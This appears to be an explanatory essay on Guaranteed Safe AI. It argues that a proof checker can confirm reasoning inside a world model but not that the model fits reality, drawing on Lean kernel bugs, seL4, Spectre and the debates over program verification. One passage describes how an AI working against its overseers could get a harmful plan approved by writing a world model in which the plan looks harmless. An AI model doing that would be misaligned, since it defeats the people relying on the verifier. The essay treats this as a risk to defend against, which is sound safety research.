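# Why AI-generated world models cannot be checked the way proofs can

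## What does it mean to prove an AI safe relative to a world model?

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals in which a separate component must show, by mathematical argument, that the consequences of an AI's output would be acceptable before that output takes effect. The argument uses a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's output would affect the world. The name and the definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Another author, Ben Goldhaber, recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the project began when several of them met at the Bletchley Park AI summit and saw that their research plans were converging. They hoped to give powerful AI the kind of numerical safety case that engineers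 already produce for bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants. Dalrymple set up a British research programme, Safeguarded AI, to build the tools.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses a power grid to explain the idea to a general audience. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide, second by second, when batteries should charge and which generators should run. The world model would be a set of equations for the lines, transformers and generators, and some account of how weather and demand vary. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the vocabulary of the world model. Dalrymple's examples, "never let voltage drop below X level" and "always maintain Y minutes of backup power", start in ordinary English, and experts then turn them into equations with AI assistance. The third component, the verifier, establishes by proof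 or by a bound that the AI's output meets the specification within the world model.

The AI first proposes an action or a policy (a rule for choosing actions from then on). The verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow from the proposal and compares the result with the specification. The proposal goes to the grid only if the chance of a violation is below a threshold that people have set beforehand. In Dalrymple's version, the AI must supply a proof as well as the controller, and a separate proof checker must accept the proof before deployment. The checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from stated axioms and rules. Once the controller is running, the operators keep comparing the real grid with the model's assumptions.

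Nora Ammann, another co-author, describes this approach on The Cognitive Revolution as related to older "boxing" proposals, which tried to make a dangerous AI safe by restricting the channels through which it could act. Here, a gate restricts the AI's outputs. Nobody needs to understand the AI behind the gate, which can be an opaque neural network trained in any way.

Programmers often prove things about software without a world model, because those proofs mostly concern inputs and outputs. Without any model of the grid, for example, one could prove that a controller never tells the same battery to charge and discharge at once. Proving that no hospital loses power does require a model of the grid, because whether the claim is true depends on what the grid does after the command arrives. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of the British programme, likewise says that a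 specification about inputs and outputs can capture some useful properties, but no physical kind of safety.

### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible effects rather than too few.

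An appendix to the paper restates this in symbols, and the symbols are worth a look because they show exactly what the guarantee is a guarantee of. Write π for the AI's policy, which takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

The world model m takes a state of the world from S and an action from A, and returns a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation (O) and the world's next state. Returning a set rather than a single distribution lets the modeller leave something open without assigning it probabilities. The specification ψ gives every pair of policy π and model m a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier V computes or estimates. The system qualifies as safe if V(π, m) falls within some permissible set.

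V does not take reality as an argument, so it gives a controller the same verdict whether the actual grid behaves as m describes or has a corroded transformer that m leaves out. The third condition of the worded definition, that the model should cover every relevant effect, has no counterpart in the formal version. Whoever builds the model must meet that condition, and a proof that starts from m cannot show that they have.

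Proponents openly accept that the guarantee is relative to a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. In his grid article, Dalrymple says the controller stays within bounds so long as its surroundings are consistent with the mathematical model. ARIA, the agency that funds the British programme, describes a certificate on its *funded projects* page as an argument that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". The dispute is over how much a relative guarantee is worth. That depends on the model's adequacy, meaning whether it fits reality closely enough for a result proved in the model to hold in the world. An adequate model need not be complete. A grid model can ignore the colour of the pylons, and how much else it can ignore depends on the specification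 and on where the system will run.

### What kind of guarantee

The word "guaranteed" suggests certainty, and critics have sometimes read it that way. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three things a verifier might provide.

- A yes-or-no proof establishes that a statement is true in the model, for instance that two subsystems will never operate at the same time.
- A sound bound establishes that a probability is no higher than some figure, for instance that there is at most a 1% chance of a subsystem's temperature exceeding 15°C while it operates. "Sound" means that the true probability, according to the model, cannot be above the stated one.
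- A converging estimate comes with a proof about the method that produced it: if the computation ran for long enough, its answer would settle on the correct value. The figure available today may still be wrong.

The converging estimate is much weaker than the other two. A program that samples simulated futures for the grid might run a million of them without including the rare combination of heat, cloud and equipment failure that brings the network down, and so report too low a risk. More computing makes such a miss less likely, but at any point nobody can be sure it hasn't happened.

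Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee, and Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that use the AI's internals to find inputs likely to break it. Levels 6 and 7 provide estimates that converge. At Level 8, the estimate also has a known margin of error after a finite run. Level 9 covers sound bounds and proofs, and Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read and check. They want Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. When the British programme revised its plans in 2024, it was prepared to work at Levels 7 to 9.

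All of these numbers are probabilities according to the model. More computation brings a converging estimate closer to the probability the model implies, so if the model has the wrong failure rate for hot transformers, the estimate will converge on the wrong answer.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification here means reasoning inside the model, such as working out whether the voltage stays above the minimum given these equations and this controller. Validation means gathering evidence from the world that the model is adequate for its use. For the grid, that might mean comparing predicted voltages with recorded ones, or heating a transformer on a test bench to see when it fails.

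NASA's software handbook has separate lists of what engineers document when they verify a simulation and when they validate it. Verifying a simulation means checking that the program computes what its designers meant it to. This is a narrower job than proving a controller safe, but both can be done without observing the real world. For verification, engineers document the techniques they used, any estimates of numerical error and the status of the work. For validation, they document how they validated the simulation "for their intended use", and under what conditions. Because validation is tied to intended use, validating a grid model for ordinary winter evenings does not automatically extend to a heatwave, or to a grid where an AI controller has started running the batteries in a way no human operator ever did.

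*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 paper on AI agents in the physical world, notes that a robot program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely, even with no flaw in the proof, if the observed state is wrong or an action's effect differs from the one modelled.

Proponents favor proof over testing because tests cover only the conditions somebody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a human stepping in. The car could still fail more often than once in a million miles if other drivers, once used to such cars, began to drive more aggressively around them. This is a fair objection to testing the car, but it applies just as well to a model of traffic validated on the same million miles. A proof may cover every situation the model describes, which no test can do, but the evidence for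 the model itself still comes from conditions that somebody observed.

### Where the world model comes from

How serious this is depends partly on who writes the model and how. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the possibilities into six levels by how much safety each would give if it were implemented. A high level does not mean that anyone can build such a model for a given system. Several levels involve probabilistic causal models, which describe what influences what, and with what probabilities, so they can be used to ask what would happen if someone intervened.

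| Level | World model | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design | No separate model to write |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Machine learning produces the model |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models | Machine learning produces the models |
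| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | AI may write them; people audit them |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | AI may write them |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | No model to write |

Level 4 relies on sound abstractions, which are simpler models that omit detail but have a counterpart for everything the underlying physics permits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such abstractions among its research directions and says that they remain challenging to construct. Even a perfect one would not be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured, because nobody can deduce them from the laws of physics alone.

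Level 5 avoids the problem of fit by not having a model, but this rules out any specification that relies on a fact about the world, as "no blackouts" seems to. One system can also mix levels. A grid probably would, with strong models of the sensors and much weaker models of the people using electricity.

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings where they know or can control the operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it stops applying. They rate it at Level 4 or 5, which is odd because Level 5 has no model. But they doubt that it will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Ammann said on The Cognitive Revolution that doing all the modelling by hand is "just not tractable"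 in most of the domains that interest the group.

AI would therefore write much of the world model. Language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which Dalrymple and colleagues think could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Another approach is to learn a probability distribution over many candidate models from data, which would give Level 2, or Level 4 if the model passed further checks. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they interact with their surroundings, while building the symbolic version that a verifier needs.

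Proponents don't want to hand all of the modelling over to AI. Dalrymple's thesis has teams of humans audit the models, because every later step assumes they are correct about what might occur. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that fully automatic modelling would expose the guarantee to the AI's mistakes and misalignment, including the possibility that the AI is deliberately working against its overseers. Such an AI could get a harmful plan approved without forging a proof if it could write a world model in which the plan was harmless.

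Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to include doubt about the model in the final probability. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a policy provably meets its specification in the model over n steps. Then one should believe that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the lower bound for a single day is about 92%. If ε is one in a hundred thousand, it is about 42%. The real chances may be much better, but the bound depends heavily on ε, which proofs inside the model cannot establish.

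In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, what people have to take on trust will lie mainly in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A small checker can accept or reject a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. The question is whether anything comparable could exist for the claim that an AI-written world model fits reality. If not, we need to ask for which kinds of system a guarantee relative to such a model is still worth having.

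## Why can a proof from an untrusted AI be accepted, and what does it leave open?

People who accept a proof from an AI they don't trust usually rely on Lean or a similar program. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to check that programs do what they are meant to. Mathematicians adopted it, and by the autumn of 2026 AI companies were publishing Lean code alongside the theorems their models had found. Some researchers now wait for Lean to verify a result before they announce it. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster made public three results that Lean had verified but held back another, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, because its verification had not finished.

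### Checking a proof step by step

A formal proof begins with a statement in a language precise enough for a program to read. Each later step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference or use an axiom, which is a statement mathematicians accept without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a mathematician pick a member from any collection that has one. The third lets different objects count as the same, as 1/2 and 2/4 do when we treat them as fractions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes all three as benign and gives a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Unfinished steps also appear in this list, because Lean records them as extra axioms.

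A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Other parts help people write proofs, sometimes with a lot of automation, but they must all give the kernel a finished proof with every step written out. The kernel treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. It rejects a bad proof in much the same way that a compiler for an ordinary language rejects a program that passes a word to a function that takes a number.

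Here is a complete proof that if p and q both hold, then "q and p" holds:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, gives the name `h` to the assumption that both hold (∧ means "and"), and puts the conclusion after the last colon. The second line is the proof, which the kernel checks from the innermost expression outward.

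1. `h` is a proof of p ∧ q, because the statement assumes one.
2. `h.right` applies a rule that turns a proof of any "a and b" into a proof of b. Here it gives a proof of q.
3. `h.left` applies the matching rule for the left-hand side and gives a proof of p.
4. `And.intro` takes a proof of one thing and a proof of another, and gives a proof of both in that order. It has received q and then p, so the result is a proof of q ∧ p.
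5. The kernel compares this with the conclusion in the first line. They match, so it accepts the proof.

If the proof had been `And.intro h.left h.right`, step 4 would have produced p ∧ q. The comparison would have failed and the kernel would have rejected the proof, even though the theorem is true and any human reader would have understood what the author meant.

### Why the author doesn't matter

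Nothing in those five steps depends on who wrote the proof. A bad step in the proof fails whether the author made a mistake or meant to deceive, and if an AI submits a thousand bad proofs followed by a good one, only the good one is accepted. Human referees, by contrast, skim the parts that look routine and go faster when they know and respect the author.

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement without a proof, and the untrusted party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where hostile code can do no damage.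 It then confirms that the statement and all the definitions behind it match those in the challenge exactly, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several kernels written by different people.

Checking a proof also takes far less work than finding one. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A blind search faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, while a checker only has to check the twenty steps it is given. Real searches are much more efficient than that, but the gap is still huge. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, contains 2.5 million lines of code that people took years to write. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a recent kernel checks all of it in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

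Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that he ran out of memory almost at once and compiled the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, though he didn't need a deeper understanding of number theory.

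Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI want to use the same asymmetry between finding and checking for controllers. Ammann gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, much like its energy. If the number always falls until the system settles, the system is stable. Finding such a function for a power grid under a neural controller may take a lot of training, but checking that the number always falls under the model's equations takes much less computation.

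### A theorem about quantum computers

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a hard problem that illustrates this. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial has degree d and variance v, then at least one variable has an influence no smaller than some fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are.

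This matters because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. If some bit always has a large influence, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, works out the polynomial that remains, and repeats until the polynomial's value hardly varies. In that case, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer.

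An earlier 19-page preprint, by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, seemed to prove this conjecture, but its argument turned out to be wrong. When Aaronson welcomed it in 2019, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he had not yet studied it carefully, but it looked clear and approachable and covered the earlier results he knew it had to cover.

In November 2026 a startup, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed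 it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Those are separate reasons, and for some results only the first is available. A month earlier OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The proof came with Lean code, but Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that no human appeared to have understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the conjecture and could not read the accompanying paper without AI help. Mathematicians would have had to set this proof aside if following a proof were the only way to trust it.

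### When the kernel is wrong

A Lean certificate still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but that the proof doesn't establish. The obvious example is the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1. The disproof was wrong, but it had no gaps and Lean accepted it because of a bug that De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains. Lean lets users define a new type by listing the ways to build its members, and the definition can refer to another type that takes parameters. If those parameters weren't used to build anything, the kernel dropped them without checking them. An author could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction.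 Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" any theorem. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied the official kernel's treatment of these definitions. Carneiro (2024) had built lean4lean partly so that people could prove things about the kernel itself, and de Moura thinks finishing that proof about the kernel would have exposed the bug.

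Lean's developers and Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew different lessons about independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura replied, in effect, that the attack had needed two distinct bugs at once. When an OpenAI researcher then helped the developers search the kernel with a cybersecurity AI, they found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught them all. That is decent evidence for running a second checker, but not a guarantee, since the Lean Language Reference records another kernel bug whose bogus proof nanoda also accepted.

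In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says people found very few such bugs in Lean over many years, until AI models became good at looking for them and there was a short spike in 2026. He had not yet seen an AI try to exploit one unless somebody had asked it to. In response to the bugs, he supervised Claude in writing a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which is a little circular, but a bug in that kernel would do harm only if the proof happened to depend on it.

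Even a perfect kernel depends on the software and hardware it runs on. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean's editor displaying its usual check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how kernels work, also lists the operating system and the hardware among the things a careful user trusts.

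Still, this trust is manageable. The same kernel checks the proofs of thousands of unrelated theorems, so fixing a bug in it protects all of them, and anyone can rerun an old proof on a new checker.

### When the statement is wrong

No kernel can tell whether a statement means what its author intended. The Xena post gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean one might write:

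```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It looks right, and Lean will compile it, but Lean won't accept a proof of it.

That mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse. If the statement had accidentally been restricted to n = 4, it would have a valid proof, which Fermat himself found, and Lean would correctly accept it. Someone who read only the theorem's name would think that Lean had verified all of Fermat's Last Theorem.

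The Lean code that comes with a paper may not state the theorem the paper announces. According to a Xena post on the collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or 13%, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and the post suggests that OpenAI simply published whatever was ready, so the count is little evidence of how often AI mistranslates mathematics. It does show that it's unwise to assume Lean has checked a paper's main result because the paper comes with Lean code. The count probably also misses subtler errors, which somebody would have to find by reading the definitions.

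The statement of a theorem and the definitions behind it can be long. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof is some evidence, because if a definition picked out the wrong group, the list would omit a real one and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad would let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

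Comparator stops an AI from altering the challenge, but if the person who wrote the challenge made a mistake, comparator will check the AI's proof against the wrong theorem.

### Proofs about software

Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof about working software depends on what happens in the world, because the software runs on a machine and exchanges data with other machines.

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with memory and devices. (This is a different sort of kernel from Lean's.) Its developers published a proof in 2009 that its C code does what its specification requires, and later extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. They also publish a list of what the proof assumes:

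- The processor and memory work as their documentation describes.
- The small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct.
- That low-level code correctly manages the caches and the buffer that translates memory addresses.
- The boot code loads the kernel properly and leaves it in the right initial state.
- No device writes to memory behind the processor's back, unless something else restrains the device or there is reason to trust it.

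The developers have narrowed some of these assumptions for particular processors, but the assumption about hardware always remains, because no proof about a program can establish that the chip running it is sound.

One of these assumptions failed most visibly in hardware, too. In 2013 the seL4 team published a proof that the kernel can stop programs from learning each other's secrets. The proof assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers say this isn't true, because the model leaves out timing. A program can learn something about other programs by measuring how long its own operations take.

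In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that made timing harder to ignore. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work may have moved data into the cache, where later reads are faster. An attacker can make the processor read secret data during this early work, then time later reads to infer what the data was. On vulnerable chips, Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, which the hardware was supposed to keep private.

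These attacks did not refute the earlier proofs of isolation, which still hold for a machine without timing, but no such machine exists. The attacks also did not affect the proofs that seL4's code follows its specification and that programs can't overwrite memory they have no right to change, because Spectre and Meltdown read data without altering it.

### Where the bugs were

Examples like this can't show how often proved software fails or why. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of data on several servers so that the service survives if some crash. Chapar stores data across servers and is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

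The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs in all.

| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
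| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could lead the tool to pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail |
| The distributed protocols themselves | 0 | |

One of the shim bugs shows how a system with a sound proof can still give a wrong answer. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A user could then see the reply to a request but not the request, which Chapar was supposed to rule out. The proof had relied on a simple model of the network that didn't allow for duplicate delivery.

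IronFleet's servers correctly ignored duplicate copies of a request, but its specification didn't require them to. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and didn't consider the feature part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether or not this counts as a bug, the proof would not have protected a customer who relied on the feature.

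Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems, which is impressive because they spent more than eight months on the project and searched specifically for such bugs. They found many in reports about mature systems without proofs. They also found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. But the three systems were research prototypes, and the researchers warn against generalising too far from 16 bugs. They also excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so they could not have found a hardware flaw like Spectre or a faulty proof checker.

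One case is hard to classify. A Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory while listing the missing entries. The proof covered what the function would return, assuming the machine had enough memory to compute it. The study counts this among the shim bugs, which seems fair, but a user who saw the server crash would say that the verified part had failed.

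So the proved part accounts for none of the 16 bugs, or one on the harshest reading, and the assumptions around it account for the rest. In a sense this had to happen, because a proof accepted by a sound checker removes one large source of failure. The system can then go wrong only through the trusted base, where an assumption may be false or the specification may describe the wrong behavior.

In these three systems, the code at fault was usually a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Programmers could test it directly by sending it duplicate packets or interrupting its disk writes, and the researchers' toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For an AI that runs a power grid, the assumptions would include the entire world model.

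## Why is there no such check for a world model?

A proof about a world model protects people in the real world only as part of a longer argument:

1. In the model M, the controller C never breaks the specification.
2. Everything the real system can do under C is something M allows.
3. So the real system never breaks the specification under C.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. A proof checker can settle line 1, because M, C and the specification are all formal objects. Line 2, the adequacy claim, compares M with a physical system such as a power grid or a city, which a proof checker can't take as input. Somebody could write a very detailed formal description of the city and prove that M allows everything in it, but that description would be another model, with its own adequacy claim. To find out whether M is adequate, people have to measure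 the real system and infer how it will behave at times and in conditions they didn't measure.

### A tank that should stay below 47 degrees

Suppose a factory has to keep a tank of liquid below 47 degrees. According to the model, the tank gains at most 2 degrees from its surroundings at each step, and a cooler removes 3 degrees whenever it runs. The controller runs the cooler for a step if the temperature is 45 or above. The tank starts below 45.

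To prove that it stays below 47, we show that if the tank is below 47 at one step, it will be below 47 at the next. There are two cases:

- If the tank is below 45, the cooler is off. The temperature rises by at most 2, so it ends below 47.
- If the tank is at 45 or above but below 47, the cooler is on. The tank gains at most 2 degrees and loses 3, so it ends below 46.

The tank starts below 47, so it stays there forever. For whole-number temperatures, the same step looks like this in Lean:

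```
theorem step (T g : Int) (h : T < 47) (gain : g ≤ 2) :
    (if T ≥ 45 then T + g - 3 else T + g) < 47 := by
  split <;> omega
```

Here `split` separates the two cases and `omega` does the arithmetic. Only the numbers describe the factory. The assumption `g ≤ 2` stands for the tank's insulation and surroundings, and the 3 stands for the cooler.

Now suppose the real heat gain reaches 4 degrees per step, perhaps because the insulation got wet. If the tank is at 44, the cooler is off and the next temperature is 48. The cooler then runs at every step, but it removes only 3 of the 4 degrees coming in, so the tank goes to 49, 50, 51 and keeps climbing. Lean still accepts the unchanged proof, because it is valid for a tank that gains at most 2 degrees per step.

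The theorem also does not show how bad a wrong number would be. If the gain never exceeded 3, the tank would stay below 48, which might well be acceptable for the factory, but there would be no upper limit if the gain stayed even slightly above 3.

A program can partly check the model by testing whether it allows every step in a log of the tank's temperatures. A single recorded rise of 4 degrees would refute the model. But the program only compares the model with the log, so it can't establish that the thermometer was right, or that the tank will never do something that isn't in the log. The adequacy claim is about everything the tank can do, so even a million entries that fit the model would not prove it.

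### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists were arguing about this in the 1980s, when the worry was nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, had mistaken the rising moon for a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York.

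In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) thought that a proof that the warning system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not predicted radar echoes from the moon, so a specification written at the time would probably have left them out, and the program could have met that specification and still raised the false alarm.

Smith pictured three things in a row: the program, the model its designers had in mind, and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith said there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. He wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He said simulation, which people often suggest when they can't test the real thing, has the same limit. A simulator is built out of the model,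 so if the model caps the tank's heat gain at 2 degrees, no number of runs will show the simulated tank gaining 4.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) thought Smith had made abstraction sound worse than it is. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores almost everything about the oranges, but the number is exactly right. Ladkin also argued that human operators don't make a specification any less rigorous, because it can be conditional. For example, an aircraft's behavior can be specified on the condition that the crew follow their manual. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can specify anything involving people, but Ladkin acknowledged that it may be harder to make sure the crew follow the manual.

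The bigger dispute began in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program verification* in the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but a machine's behavior depends on physical causes. Fetzer therefore concluded that proof could never be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance.

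In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied just as harshly that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had promised just that. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

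In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a commentary on the dispute, Barwise (1989) also quoted Hoare's sentence. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Barwise had left out four words. Hoare had written about the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer was right. If he meant the description, Hoare was right, but the result is only as useful as the description is accurate.

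Barwise called the mistake of treating a model and the thing it models as the same the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought the gap between them was more serious in some cases than in others. People design computers and understand them well, so a proof that a program computes the right thing is usually a reliable guide to what the machine will do. A computer's surroundings are much harder to model, and Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. The users are especially hard to model, with their beliefs about the program and their reasons for using it.

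John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed with Fetzer's conclusion but drew a very similar distinction. His draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), uses the example of a program that directs landings at an airport. A specification could require the program to clear a plane to land only after detecting that the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets that specification is a purely mathematical question. A specification could also require that the planes land safely, but this depends on the sensors, the radios, the obedience of the pilots and the absence of planes that aren't using the system. McCarthy said that whether the planes land safely becomes a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and planes. Such a theory is a world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues made part of Guaranteed Safe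 AI 35 years later.

The two camps disagreed less about what a proof establishes than their letters suggest. They mostly disagreed about whether a proof was worth having, and McCarthy thought it was. He saw program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as any other branch.

### Many models fit the same data

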